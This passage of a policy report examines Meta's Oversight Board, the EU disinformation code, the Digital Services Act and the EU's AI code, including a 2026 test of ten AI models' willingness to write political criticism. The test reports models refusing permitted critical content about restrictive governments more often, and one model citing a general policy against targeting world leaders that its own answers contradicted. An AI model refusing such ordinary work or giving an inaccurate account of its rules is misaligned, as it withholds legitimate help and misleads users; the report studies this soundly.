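The Board issued a statement in both countries, but Brazil's top electoral court could do more. It gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the two candidates equally, as The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reported, and it doubled a daily fine over an earlier order about how Meta displayed political content.

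### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It would instead rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. He said earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". Many observers took the changes as an attempt to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration.

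Meta had not asked the Board for an advisory opinion first, though it had done so on cross-check and COVID-19 misinformation. In its initial statement, the Board welcomed the rethinking of fact-checking and said it would work with Meta in the coming weeks to understand the details, so it seems to have known few of them. In April the Board published its first rulings since the announcement, with 17 recommendations. It said Meta had acted "hastily" (CNA, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026) and had not disclosed whether it had assessed the effect on human rights beforehand.

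None of this reversed the overhaul, because the Board has no power to stop Meta from rewriting its rules. In April the Board recommended that Meta continually compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of fact-checking. At the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

Meta did consult the Board later, asking in November 2025 which countries to leave out when it took Community Notes abroad. In March 2026 the Board advised Meta to exclude or take great care with repressive states, countries with armed conflict or a major election ahead, and countries with a history of coordinated disinformation (Jahangir 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Meta also told the Board that a note has no effect on how widely a post spreads or whether its author earns money from it. By September Meta was planning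 to test the system in 16 South American countries (FinanzNachrichten 2026, *Meta*), and the Board was again warning of the risks. So the Board had some influence over how Meta extended the policy, but Meta had already made the main decision without it.

The Board criticized Meta, which pays for it, and still got new money a year later. That is decent evidence that its members speak freely. But Meta may tolerate criticism because it has so little effect on the company. Meta kept its policy, and the funding cuts that Platformer reported followed the next year.

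### Measuring the Board's effect

The main argument for the Board is that its advice affects far more people than its rulings do. Since early 2025, for example, users who commit a first minor violation have been able to take a short course instead of receiving a strike, as the Board had recommended. Nearly 3 million people started the course in three months, and more than 80% of them finished it. Meta now also tells users when it has removed their post at a government's request. Turner reports that the notification rate rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

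The Board has also made Meta disclose information about its moderation. During the Board's inquiry into the Arabic word *shaheed*, roughly "martyr", Meta revealed that the word accounted for more removals than any other. After the Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta's moderation of content about Israel and Palestine was biased, Meta hired BSR, the consultancy that also assessed GIFCT. BSR concluded that Facebook's moderation in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression.

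It is harder to show that the Board caused particular changes in what people post. Its data team compared public posts from March to August 2024, before Meta relaxed the rule on *shaheed*, with posts from October 2024 to April 2025, after the change. The daily number of posts that used the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose 19.5%. But Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, which would have led many people to write about martyrs under any rule. The Board also reports a 29% rise in Instagram posts with an Iranian protest slogan after Meta allowed it. That comparison used the same pages, groups and accounts, which rules out a change in who was posting as the cause, but not a change in events. A better test would compare affected posts with similar posts that the new rule did not touch.

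The Board depends on Meta for much of its data, and in its five-year review it concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Its founders hoped that other platforms would submit to outside review, perhaps by the same Board, but none has.

### A bid for a role in AI

The Board has now turned to AI companies. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to find out whether laws against criticising a government affect what models will write for people in other countries. It published the results in July.

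It chose five places that enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have none or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It picked four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. The seven standard requests were for a critical protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no political opinions, an argument justifying violence, and a limerick depicting or endorsing violence. It sent each request to each model five times, in English and from an Australian internet address. Of the 14,000 attempts, 13,524 produced a response. Software sorted the responses into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

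| Type of request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Models refused to criticise restrictive governments more than twice as often as permissive ones, but the rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, refused none about permissive places and 30% about restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59% respectively. It produced a flyer against Donald Trump all five times but never produced one against Xi Jinping, and in some refusals it claimed to have a general policy against targeting world leaders.

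The models may be reacting to politically sensitive subjects in general rather than to restrictive law, since Taiwan protects speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The Board accepts that it cannot identify the cause. It also tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use. Its report contains an error in the results for individual models. According to one passage, Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but according to a table it refused a quarter of those about Taiwan. Somebody seems to have switched the labels on the Google and DeepSeek figures. The error doesn't affect the overall 14%, which matches the table's figures.

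The Board asked AI companies to publish government requests that affect what their models produce, and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy is the reason for a refusal. It had made similar demands of Meta, which must reply within 60 days. AI companies don't have to reply, and PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the Associated Press got no immediate response from those it contacted. The Board used only the access that any paying customer could buy, whereas outside assessors have developers' permission to examine their models or safety practices. It could therefore test companies that had never agreed to a review, but it could not look at their training data or internal rules.

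Quartz (2026) reported in May that to work for other companies, the Board would need changes to the legal documents that govern it. The Board had already taken formal steps in that direction, but GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* (2026), quoting Engadget, reports that Meta had so far declined to go along.

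## Written promises and company reports: the EU disinformation code

The Oversight Board rules on particular posts at one company. The EU's disinformation code covers several companies and deals with their systems, such as those for selling advertising or labeling false claims. Each signatory promises in writing to take certain steps and then reports on its own performance, and nobody rules on individual cases.

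### From a promise to a number

A company joins by filing a subscription document, which lists the commitments and measures it accepts and the services they cover. A commitment is a general aim, and a measure is a specific step towards it. The full text, the Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, contains 43 commitments and 128 measures, although one European Commission page gives 44 commitments. A company that leaves out a measure as irrelevant to its service has to explain why. It can also drop a measure later, after showing a draft of the change to the Task-force, a standing committee of signatories, media regulators and EU bodies that the Commission chairs. The Task-force discusses the draft, but the company makes the final decision.

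Most measures come with a list of things to report, including descriptions of the company's policies and figures, usually for each EU country. Signatories to the 2022 version had six months to put their measures into practice and seven to file a first report. Since then, very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have reported every six months and other signatories once a year. The reports go into a public online archive called the Transparency Centre.

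Commitment 1, for example, is to cut off the advertising income of people who spread disinformation. Measure 1.1 tells companies that sell advertising space to adopt and enforce policies that keep adverts away from disinformation and from sources that repeatedly break the rules. Each company describes its policies and reports how often it enforced them in each country. It also estimates how much money its actions kept from such sources, using a conversion rate supplied by the consultancy Ebiquity. If a company blocked 10 million adverts from a site and the rate were €2 per thousand adverts, it would report €20,000.

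Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025 has "N/A" in all of these places. For Facebook and Instagram, Meta accepts Commitment 1, which is to defund disinformation, but not Measure 1.1 or Measure 1.2, which covers barring repeat offenders from earning advertising income. Under this commitment it accepts only the measures on telling advertisers where their adverts appear and giving auditors access. Meta can therefore accept the commitment without reporting any money withheld.

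Meta does report figures under Commitment 2, which covers false claims in adverts. It said it removed more than 250,000 adverts in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein over the six months for harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or interference with voting. But in the summary of the same report, Meta said it removed more than 6 million adverts for breaking its misinformation policy. The larger number may cover more kinds of breach, but Meta doesn't explain the difference beside either figure.

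Some of the country figures can't be right. Meta lists more adverts removed for those particular breaches than for all reasons combined in Germany (over 23,000 against over 21,000) and Estonia (over 2,700 against over 700). Each column adds up to roughly the total Meta gives, so somebody probably put the national totals next to the wrong countries. Meta updated this part of the report in June 2026 and the error is still there. Even correct figures would not show how many false adverts Meta missed.

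### What the rewrite fixed

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and members of the advertising industry signed the 2018 version of the code, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later, according to Briggs's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. The European Commission published its evaluation of the first year in September 2020. In the press release, *Disinformation* (2020), it called the code "a very valuable instrument" for structured dialogue but attributed the code's shortcomings mainly to self-regulation. An outside study for the Commission, *Study for the Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), was less critical. It concluded that the code had produced positive results, though the people consulted disagreed about how effective self-regulation was.

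Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* lists several of the faults the Commission found, including missing performance indicators and a lack of shared definitions. Other monitors added that nobody independent was checking the companies' claims. The Commission issued guidance in May 2021, and more than twice as many signatories as in 2018 presented the rewritten code in June 2022. The signatories now included fact-checkers and campaign groups as well as platforms.

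| Fault in the 2018 version | Change in 2022 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| No performance indicators | Set descriptions and figures for most measures, on a common template | Companies could leave items blank |
| Vague commitments | 128 specific measures | Each signatory still chose its own |
| No shared definitions | One broad definition of disinformation, and a promise to agree one for political adverts | No agreed way to measure how much disinformation there is |
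| No independent checks | A public archive, and regulators and researchers on the Task-force | No compulsory audit until July 2025 |

The new definition is wider than the one the Commission used in 2018. It includes misinformation, which people may share without intending to deceive, as well as foreign influence operations. Companies therefore don't have to prove intent, but they have far more material to count.

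### Grading the reports

The indicators let outsiders grade the companies. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, assessed the first reports under the new code, 859 pages in total, which five companies published in early 2023. Two people separately scored every measure in each section as 1 for poor, 2 for adequate or 3 for good, and the lead authors settled any disagreements.

The average score was 1.9. Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0, the lowest possible score. Even without Twitter, companies left out some of the required description in 49% of the relevant measures and some of the required figures in 58%. Average scores were lowest for help for researchers, at 1.6, and highest for political advertising, at 2.2. However, three of the five companies had opted out of most of the advertising measures because they banned political adverts.

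The reports often had basic gaps. When asked how it taught people to judge information, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. The template listed twelve manipulative tactics, such as creating fake accounts, and Microsoft gave figures for four of them. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly active users, about 1/750 of Meta's estimate of around 5% for its own platforms. Mündges and Park call TikTok's figure implausible, though they did not investigate it.

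The most detailed later evaluation came from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers, fact-checkers and media literacy groups. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) covered the reports from Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok for January to June 2024. It assessed eight commitments, all on help for users, researchers or fact-checkers, so its findings don't extend to advertising or fake accounts. Two reviewers graded the reports on each service for completeness and checked claims against outside sources where they could. EDMO also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about how useful the companies' efforts were in practice.

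| | Meta | Google | TikTok | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for reporting on eight commitments | 6 partial, 2 low | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | 2 high, 6 partial | 8 low |
| Experts' view of help for users | Mixed | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Experts' view of help for fact-checkers | Good | Good | Very poor | Poor |
| Experts' view of help for researchers | Excellent | Good | Poor | Very poor |

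Only four of the 32 grades for reporting were high, and twelve were low. TikTok had no low grades, partly because it published how many researchers in each country had used its data tools, but the experts thought its help for researchers was poor. Meta's reports were patchier, yet the experts rated its help for researchers excellent. A company's report can apparently be better or worse than the programme it describes.

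The experts' ratings are weaker evidence than the grades. EDMO recruited the experts through its own network, and they gave between 21 and 41 valid answers on each subject. For Microsoft, they were asked to assess seven tools, activities or partnerships, only one of which involved LinkedIn. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, while companies were publicly withdrawing from parts of the code, which may have affected their view of the previous year. The grades have problems too. Botan and Meyer rate TikTok's reporting on media literacy as high in their summary but partial in the detailed section. They also accept that Microsoft's low grades partly reflect the different risks of its services.

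Fact-checkers reached a similar verdict on the fact-checking part of the code. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) reviewed the September 2024 reports in *Fact-checking and related Risk-Mitigation Measures for Disinformation* (2024). It later summarised its findings by saying that every platform fell short to some degree (EFCSN, 2025). Many fact-checking organisations depend on money from platforms, so they have a stake in the findings, but EDMO's grades support the same verdict.

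### What outsiders could not check

A complete report can still be untrue, and Mündges and Park's scores measure only whether companies answered the questions. To find out whether a platform removes fake followers, for example, researchers would have to buy some and see whether the platform removes them, as NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has done. Testing 128 measures this way would be expensive, and many would require data that only the platform has.

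Some promises are even harder to verify. Companies answered several questions by writing that they took part in the Task-force. Without minutes or interviews, outsiders can't tell whether a company contributed or just attended.

Botan and Meyer had the most trouble assessing the effects of the platforms' measures. Platforms reported that their labels and campaigns had reached millions of people, but hardly ever said what those people did next. TikTok was an exception and reported how often users decided not to share a video after seeing a warning. Google gave large figures for how many people saw its fact-check panels, but little on whether the panels changed what anyone believed or shared.

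Under Commitment 41 of the 2022 code, signatories promised to develop "structural indicators", common measures of whether the code was reducing disinformation on each platform and across the EU. The working group missed the deadline of nine months after signing. The European Commission says a first set has been published, but Mündges and Park, writing in July 2024, considered the promise unfulfilled.

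In a pilot study, the company TrustLab measured "discoverability" by searching each platform for keywords linked to false claims and calculating the share of results that were false or misleading. This allows comparisons between platforms, but most people on TikTok or Instagram watch what the feed gives them and may never search for such a claim. A platform could improve its score by removing false claims from its search results and still recommend the same videos. The pilot also covered only three countries. EDMO proposed a broader set of indicators, including the sources and audience of disinformation, but Mündges and Park found some of them too vague to apply.

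A better measure would need a random sample of what people actually see, and only the platforms can draw one. Somebody would then have to judge the truth of thousands of posts in more than twenty languages. The companies also have a reason to disagree about the method, because a common score would publicly rank them. A falling score would still not prove that the code caused the fall.

### X leaves

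Twitter accepted the 2022 code before Elon Musk bought the company late that year. In February 2023 the Commission said Twitter's first report was short of data and contained no commitment to support fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). Mündges and Park found the report incomplete on every measure they graded, and much of its text seemed to be copied from Twitter's website.

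On 26 May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, announced that Twitter had left the disinformation code. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote (quoted in Hendrix, *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2023). He pointed out that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the Digital Services Act on 25 August. Twitter had said nothing, according to Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023), and Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible for the code, insisted that the code remained strong.

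A signatory only has to notify the Task-force to leave, and the code contains no penalty for leaving. After Twitter, now X, withdrew, it no longer had to keep the code's detailed promises or file six-monthly reports, though it still had to obey the law. Its withdrawal probably changed little on the platform itself, because the company had already stopped doing much of what it had promised. The reports did help here, since Twitter's empty report in February was a public warning three months before it left.

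### The cuts of January 2025

The other large platforms stayed but reduced their promises. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, which would form the basis for the code's new status under the DSA. From July, when the change took effect, auditors would check every promise a very large platform had made.

Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these documents with those of 2022. The organisation, a campaign group and itself a signatory, counted the measures each of eleven services had accepted. The total fell by 31%, from 845 to 581. The figures below add up its counts by company, so a measure that applies to two services counts twice.

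| Company | Services | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 3 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |

The 31% figure understates the retreat because it includes many measures about administering the code, such as attending the Task-force and updating the archive, which companies mostly kept. Without those, the average service went from about 45 measures to 25, a cut of 44%. By 2025, more than half of the measures an average service accepted were about administering the code. The deepest cuts were in support for fact-checkers (64%), political advertising (55%) and help for researchers (52%).

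Google had the clearest position on fact-checking. In a letter to the Commission that Axios obtained and reported in *Scoop* (2025), its global affairs president, Kent Walker, wrote that the requirement "simply isn't appropriate" for its services. Google would not add fact checks to search results or YouTube videos, or use them to rank or remove content. In its subscription document, it called the measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". This echoes the code's wording on when a signatory may unsubscribe, so Google was using an opt-out that the signatories had written into the text.

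According to Axios, fact-checking had never been part of Google's content moderation. Yet Botan and Meyer gave Google a high grade for reporting on its fact-checking commitment in the first half of 2024, because it described its fact-check panels and its tests of them in detail. Google dropped the commitment within months, so its good report had not shown whether it meant to continue.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also dropped every fact-checking measure, saying they were out of proportion to the risks on its service. But in its August 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk of election misinformation as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its remedies. LinkedIn said it abandoned its media literacy promises because terms such as "critical thinking" were too vague, which created "auditing challenges". Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is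 more specific than the DSA, whose broad duties auditors already have to check.

Companies had better excuses for some of the other cuts. All of them dropped Commitment 27, a promise to fund an independent body to vet researchers who want access to sensitive data. The DSA now requires very large platforms to give researchers access, although it doesn't oblige them to pay for the body that EDMO had been working to create. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures because they ban such adverts. That is a weaker excuse, since a ban also needs enforcing, and Democracy Reporting International had found politicians getting around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok said it would still try to publish enforcement figures.

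TikTok said it would keep its remaining promises to fact-checkers only if other signatories with similar services did the same. The company was describing the free-riding problem, and if Meta left, TikTok would probably follow.

The coming audits explain the cuts better than Donald Trump's return to the White House two days before the documents came out. LinkedIn named the audits as a reason, and they also explain the timing, since companies had to file new documents before the conversion. American technology companies were trying to please Trump, and EU rules on speech were an obvious target. But Meta, whose chief executive had just attacked fact-checking in public, cut the least, and Microsoft cut the most. Politics may still have made it easier to cut so much at once.

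### Meta stays, with a reservation

Facebook and Instagram kept nearly all of their fact-checking measures in January 2025, but Meta added a note that it would continue to assess whether they should apply. Meta repeated this reservation for every practice covered in its report for the second half of 2025, which was among the first platform reports since the code was brought under the DSA. It wrote that, in line with its announcement of 7 January 2025, "we continue to evaluate the applicability of these practices to Meta products", and that it might make adjustments as it introduced Community Notes. The statement gives no deadline or criteria for the evaluation.

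Meta was still doing much of what it had promised. Independent fact-checkers kept rating content in the EU after Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and Meta banned adverts containing material they had rated false. Under its commitment on misleading adverts, Meta reported no new steps and planned none for the next six months.

Meta was already doing less under Measure 1.5 while remaining signed up to it. The measure covers independent audits of how companies keep adverts away from harmful content, and the code gives accreditation by the Media Rating Council, an American auditing body, as an example. Meta reported that it was "not seeking further first-party" accreditation from the council and pointed instead to certificates from the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an advertising industry body. The code also accepts these as evidence, so Meta did not need to change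 its subscription. If it decides to end fact-checking in the EU as well, it will have to send the Task-force a revised document and explain why, but it won't need the Task-force's consent.

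## How law gives a voluntary code force: the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Meta could drop its fact-checking promises in the EU without breaking the disinformation code, but it would still have to satisfy the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges very large platforms to deal with certain risks whether or not they have signed the code. According to Jahangir (2025), in *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Stephan Mündges, who co-wrote the study that graded the code's first reports, said that if Meta brought Community Notes to Europe, the DSA would require it to demonstrate that the notes work.

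### From a legal duty to a code

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It lists four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's well-being. Disinformation is not listed separately, but it counts when it could cause one of the listed harms, for example by misleading voters.

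Article 35 then requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. It lists examples such as changing the algorithm that recommends posts, adding moderation staff and labelling deepfakes. It also lists working with other platforms through a code of conduct.

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and it must explain why it rejects any of them.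 It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential passages from the public version, but regulators can still read them.

Article 45 of the Digital Services Act requires the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to encourage voluntary codes of conduct and to assess whether they have clear objectives and ways to measure progress. The signatories of the disinformation code asked for this assessment in October 2024, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns 2025). Both bodies approved the code on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July. They also called on the signatories to implement the overdue structural indicators, so the code was recognised under the Act before anyone could reliably measure its effect.

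### What changed on 1 July 2025

Since that date, auditors have had to check whether very large platforms keep their promises under the code as well as their legal duties. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) states that full adherence to the code "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigation measure". This helps both platforms and regulators, because the code gives specifics that Article 35, which requires such measures, leaves vague. A regulator judging whether a platform has made a reasonable effort against fake accounts, for example, can now refer to a text that the industry helped to write.

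Signing is still voluntary. A company can still choose its measures, and it can still leave.

The Commission's announcement leaves unclear whether "full adherence" means accepting every relevant measure or keeping whatever promises a company has made. None of the four big platform companies accepted the whole code in January 2025, so under the first reading the Commission could refuse to give most of them credit. Under the second, a company could earn credit by promising very little. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, warns about the second reading. An auditor would judge a platform only on the commitments it had signed up to, and the platform could then use a good result to defend its record.

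The code's new status also applies only within the EU. Colette Wahlqvist of International Media Support, a Danish organisation that supports journalism, told Jahangir that countries hoping to join the EU, such as Moldova and Ukraine, had relied heavily on the code in their negotiations with platforms, because the DSA doesn't protect them. The companies' retreat from the code weakens these countries' case, and the audits don't make up for that.

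### Three platforms under the same law

Three hypothetical video platforms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have 50 million users in the EU and a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. On all three, networks of fake accounts push one candidate's clips into millions of feeds before an election.

Alder signs up to the code's measures against fake accounts and follows them. Its auditor gives a positive opinion, and the Commission may accept the measures as a suitable way to reduce the risk. But under the DSA's preamble, taking part in a code should not in itself create a presumption of compliance. If fake accounts are still widespread during the election, the Commission can open a case against Alder too.

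Birch signs the same measures and then dismisses the team that carried them out. The auditor gives a negative opinion, and Birch has a month to respond. If signatories systematically fail to comply with the code, Article 45 allows the Commission and the national regulators to "invite" them to take the necessary action, but it includes no penalty. Article 74 reserves the largest fines for companies that infringe the DSA itself, disobey an interim order, or break a commitment that the Commission has made binding during formal proceedings. Breaking an ordinary promise under the code is not on that list, so to fine Birch, the Commission would have to prove that it had failed in its duty to reduce risk under Article 35. The negative audit would be good evidence of that failure.

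Cedar never signs the code, so its auditor has no promises to check, but still checks whether Cedar assessed and reduced the risk. Cedar has to show that its own measures are good enough. If the Commission invites Cedar to join the code and it refuses without a proper explanation, the Commission can consider the refusal when deciding whether Cedar has broken the law.

All three face the same maximum fine of 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €600 million each. The maximum fine for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information is 1%, which is €100 million. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €1.4 million for each company, until the company obeys a decision.

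A company that did not want to sign the code can still end up in it. Under Article 75, a very large platform that has broken one of the DSA's special duties for platforms of its size must propose an action plan. The plan can include a commitment to join a code, and the Commission can enforce the requirements on the plan with daily penalties.

Interface thinks the platforms weakened their position when they cut their promises before July 2025, because they gave up a framework they had helped write and now have to prove that other measures satisfy the law. That is right if the Commission presses non-signatories hard for proof. If it doesn't, Cedar is safer than Birch, because an auditor can show that a company broke a specific written promise much more easily than the Commission can show that its efforts were unreasonable. A cautious company would therefore sign only the measures it already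 carries out, which fits the cuts of January 2025.

### Audits and reports so far

Nineteen companies published the first round of DSA audits at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) analysed the published reports and found that, from the first round to the second, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%.

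These figures are hard to use as a measure of safety because the audited company supplies benchmarks for its own audit. Under the EU's audit rules, which EURLexa reproduces, an auditor who has remarks on a company's benchmarks can add them and still give a "positive with comments" opinion. Suppose Birch defined success as reviewing every report of a fake account within three days. An auditor could confirm this without finding out how many fake accounts remained. The rise in positive opinions may therefore reflect better compliance, easier benchmarks or companies' growing experience of audits. Mündges told Jahangir that the DSA gives platforms "wiggle room" here, and that without more guidance from the Commission nobody can measure the quality of an audit.

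The second-round audits mostly covered the period before the code's status changed on 1 July 2025. X's audit, for example, covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025). Interface wrote in November 2025 that no auditor had yet examined a code. The Commission chose 1 July so that the code's audits would run alongside the DSA audits, EUbusiness reports. If companies keep to the first round's timing, audits covering the code's first full year should appear around the end of 2026.

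On 24 March 2026 the signatories filed their first reports under the code's new status in the Transparency Centre, covering July to December 2025. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reported, along with fact-checkers, researchers and advertising bodies, and the reports had separate chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections. The companies are still reporting on themselves. A competent auditor ought to notice errors such as the misplaced country figures in Meta's report, so the first code audits will be a fair test of whether anyone is checking the figures.

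The EU's code on illegal hate speech, which also became a DSA code of conduct in 2025, gives some reason for caution. Interface reports that platforms' removal of hate speech during monitoring exercises improved at first, then levelled off and eventually declined. The audits are supposed to prevent such a decline, but there is no evidence yet that they can.

### The cases against X and TikTok

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million after a two-year investigation. Its main complaint was that X's blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy, misled users about who was behind an account. It also objected to X's archive of adverts and to the obstacles X created for researchers who wanted public data.

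All three complaints behind the fine concerned duties that apply to X directly under the DSA, not its departure from the disinformation code more than two years earlier. The Commission had also begun to investigate how X dealt with information manipulation, including whether Community Notes worked, but its December decision left that part open. That part matters most for the code, since X is a real example of Cedar's situation. A ruling on it would show how much proof the Commission demands from a platform that relies on its own methods.

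In July 2026 the Commission approved X's action plan to correct the breaches, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) quotes a reaction calling it an important step in the right direction. X could leave the code, but it must comply with the DSA as long as it operates in the EU. The plan is still only a promise, though Article 75 requires an independent audit of how X carries it out.

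The case against TikTok, which had signed the code, is closer to the code's subject. In late 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* that Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents describing large, bot-amplified disinformation campaigns on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result, and in December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. Signing the 2022 code did not prevent the investigation, but the code had no formal status under the DSA at the time, so the case can't show how much credit the Commission now gives to signatories.

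### Objections from Washington and from free-speech advocates

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X. According to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, this was the department's second intervention in three months on behalf of one of Elon Musk's companies. Brett Shumate, head of the department's Civil Division, accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against companies outside its jurisdiction. Other US officials have described the DSA as censorship.

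Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission was enforcing them objectively. He said the Commission had plenty of evidence and would leave the decision to the court. He also didn't expect the case to affect trade talks with Washington.

None of the complaints behind the X fine required X to remove a post, so the charge of censorship fits it badly. The charge is a better objection to the disinformation code, because most disinformation is legal. A company that faces a fine of 6% of turnover for failing to reduce a vaguely defined risk has a reason to remove or hide legal posts to be safe, even if no government orders it to. Interface, which wants the codes monitored more strictly, shares some of this worry. It warns that informal negotiations in which the Commission has great influence can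 turn into obligations on politically sensitive subjects, and that this could lead platforms to remove too much as well as too little. The Commission helps to shape the codes, judges whether they are good enough and enforces the law behind them, and no independent body reviews that work.

Defenders of the code reply that it covers how platforms work and doesn't require them to delete particular posts. The text of the DSA gives this decent support. Article 34 lists damage to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms have to assess, and Article 35 requires them to consider fundamental rights when they choose a remedy. But these safeguards depend on the same self-assessments and audits as the platforms' other duties. If a platform quietly stopped recommending legal political videos, its users would probably find that very hard to prove.

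### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU has used a similar method for AI. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. All providers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are broad, and the Act calls for a code of practice to explain how companies can meet them.

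Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the AI code, with comments from more than a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others, whereas the signatories of the disinformation code wrote it themselves. The AI code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of the most capable models need the safety chapter, in which they promise to write a framework for managing severe risks, report to the Commission on each new model and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test it.

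Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. An AI company can therefore still choose which commitments to make, but only by whole chapters, whereas the platforms could drop single measures.

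Signing the AI code also has more legal effect than signing a code under the DSA. Under the DSA, the Commission "may" treat adherence as a suitable measure. Under the AI Act, a provider can rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets the duties the code covers, until formal European standards replace it. Unlike the code, those standards will give providers that follow them a presumption of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta must do this for every duty, and xAI must do it for transparency and copyright.

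The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

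The AI Act relies more on the Commission's own experts, instead of requiring a yearly audit as the DSA does. This avoids having companies set benchmarks for auditors they pay, but it makes the system depend on how many capable people the Commission can hire. The enforcement powers are only months old, so it is too early to say whether Meta's refusal has harmed the company.

### California's SB 813

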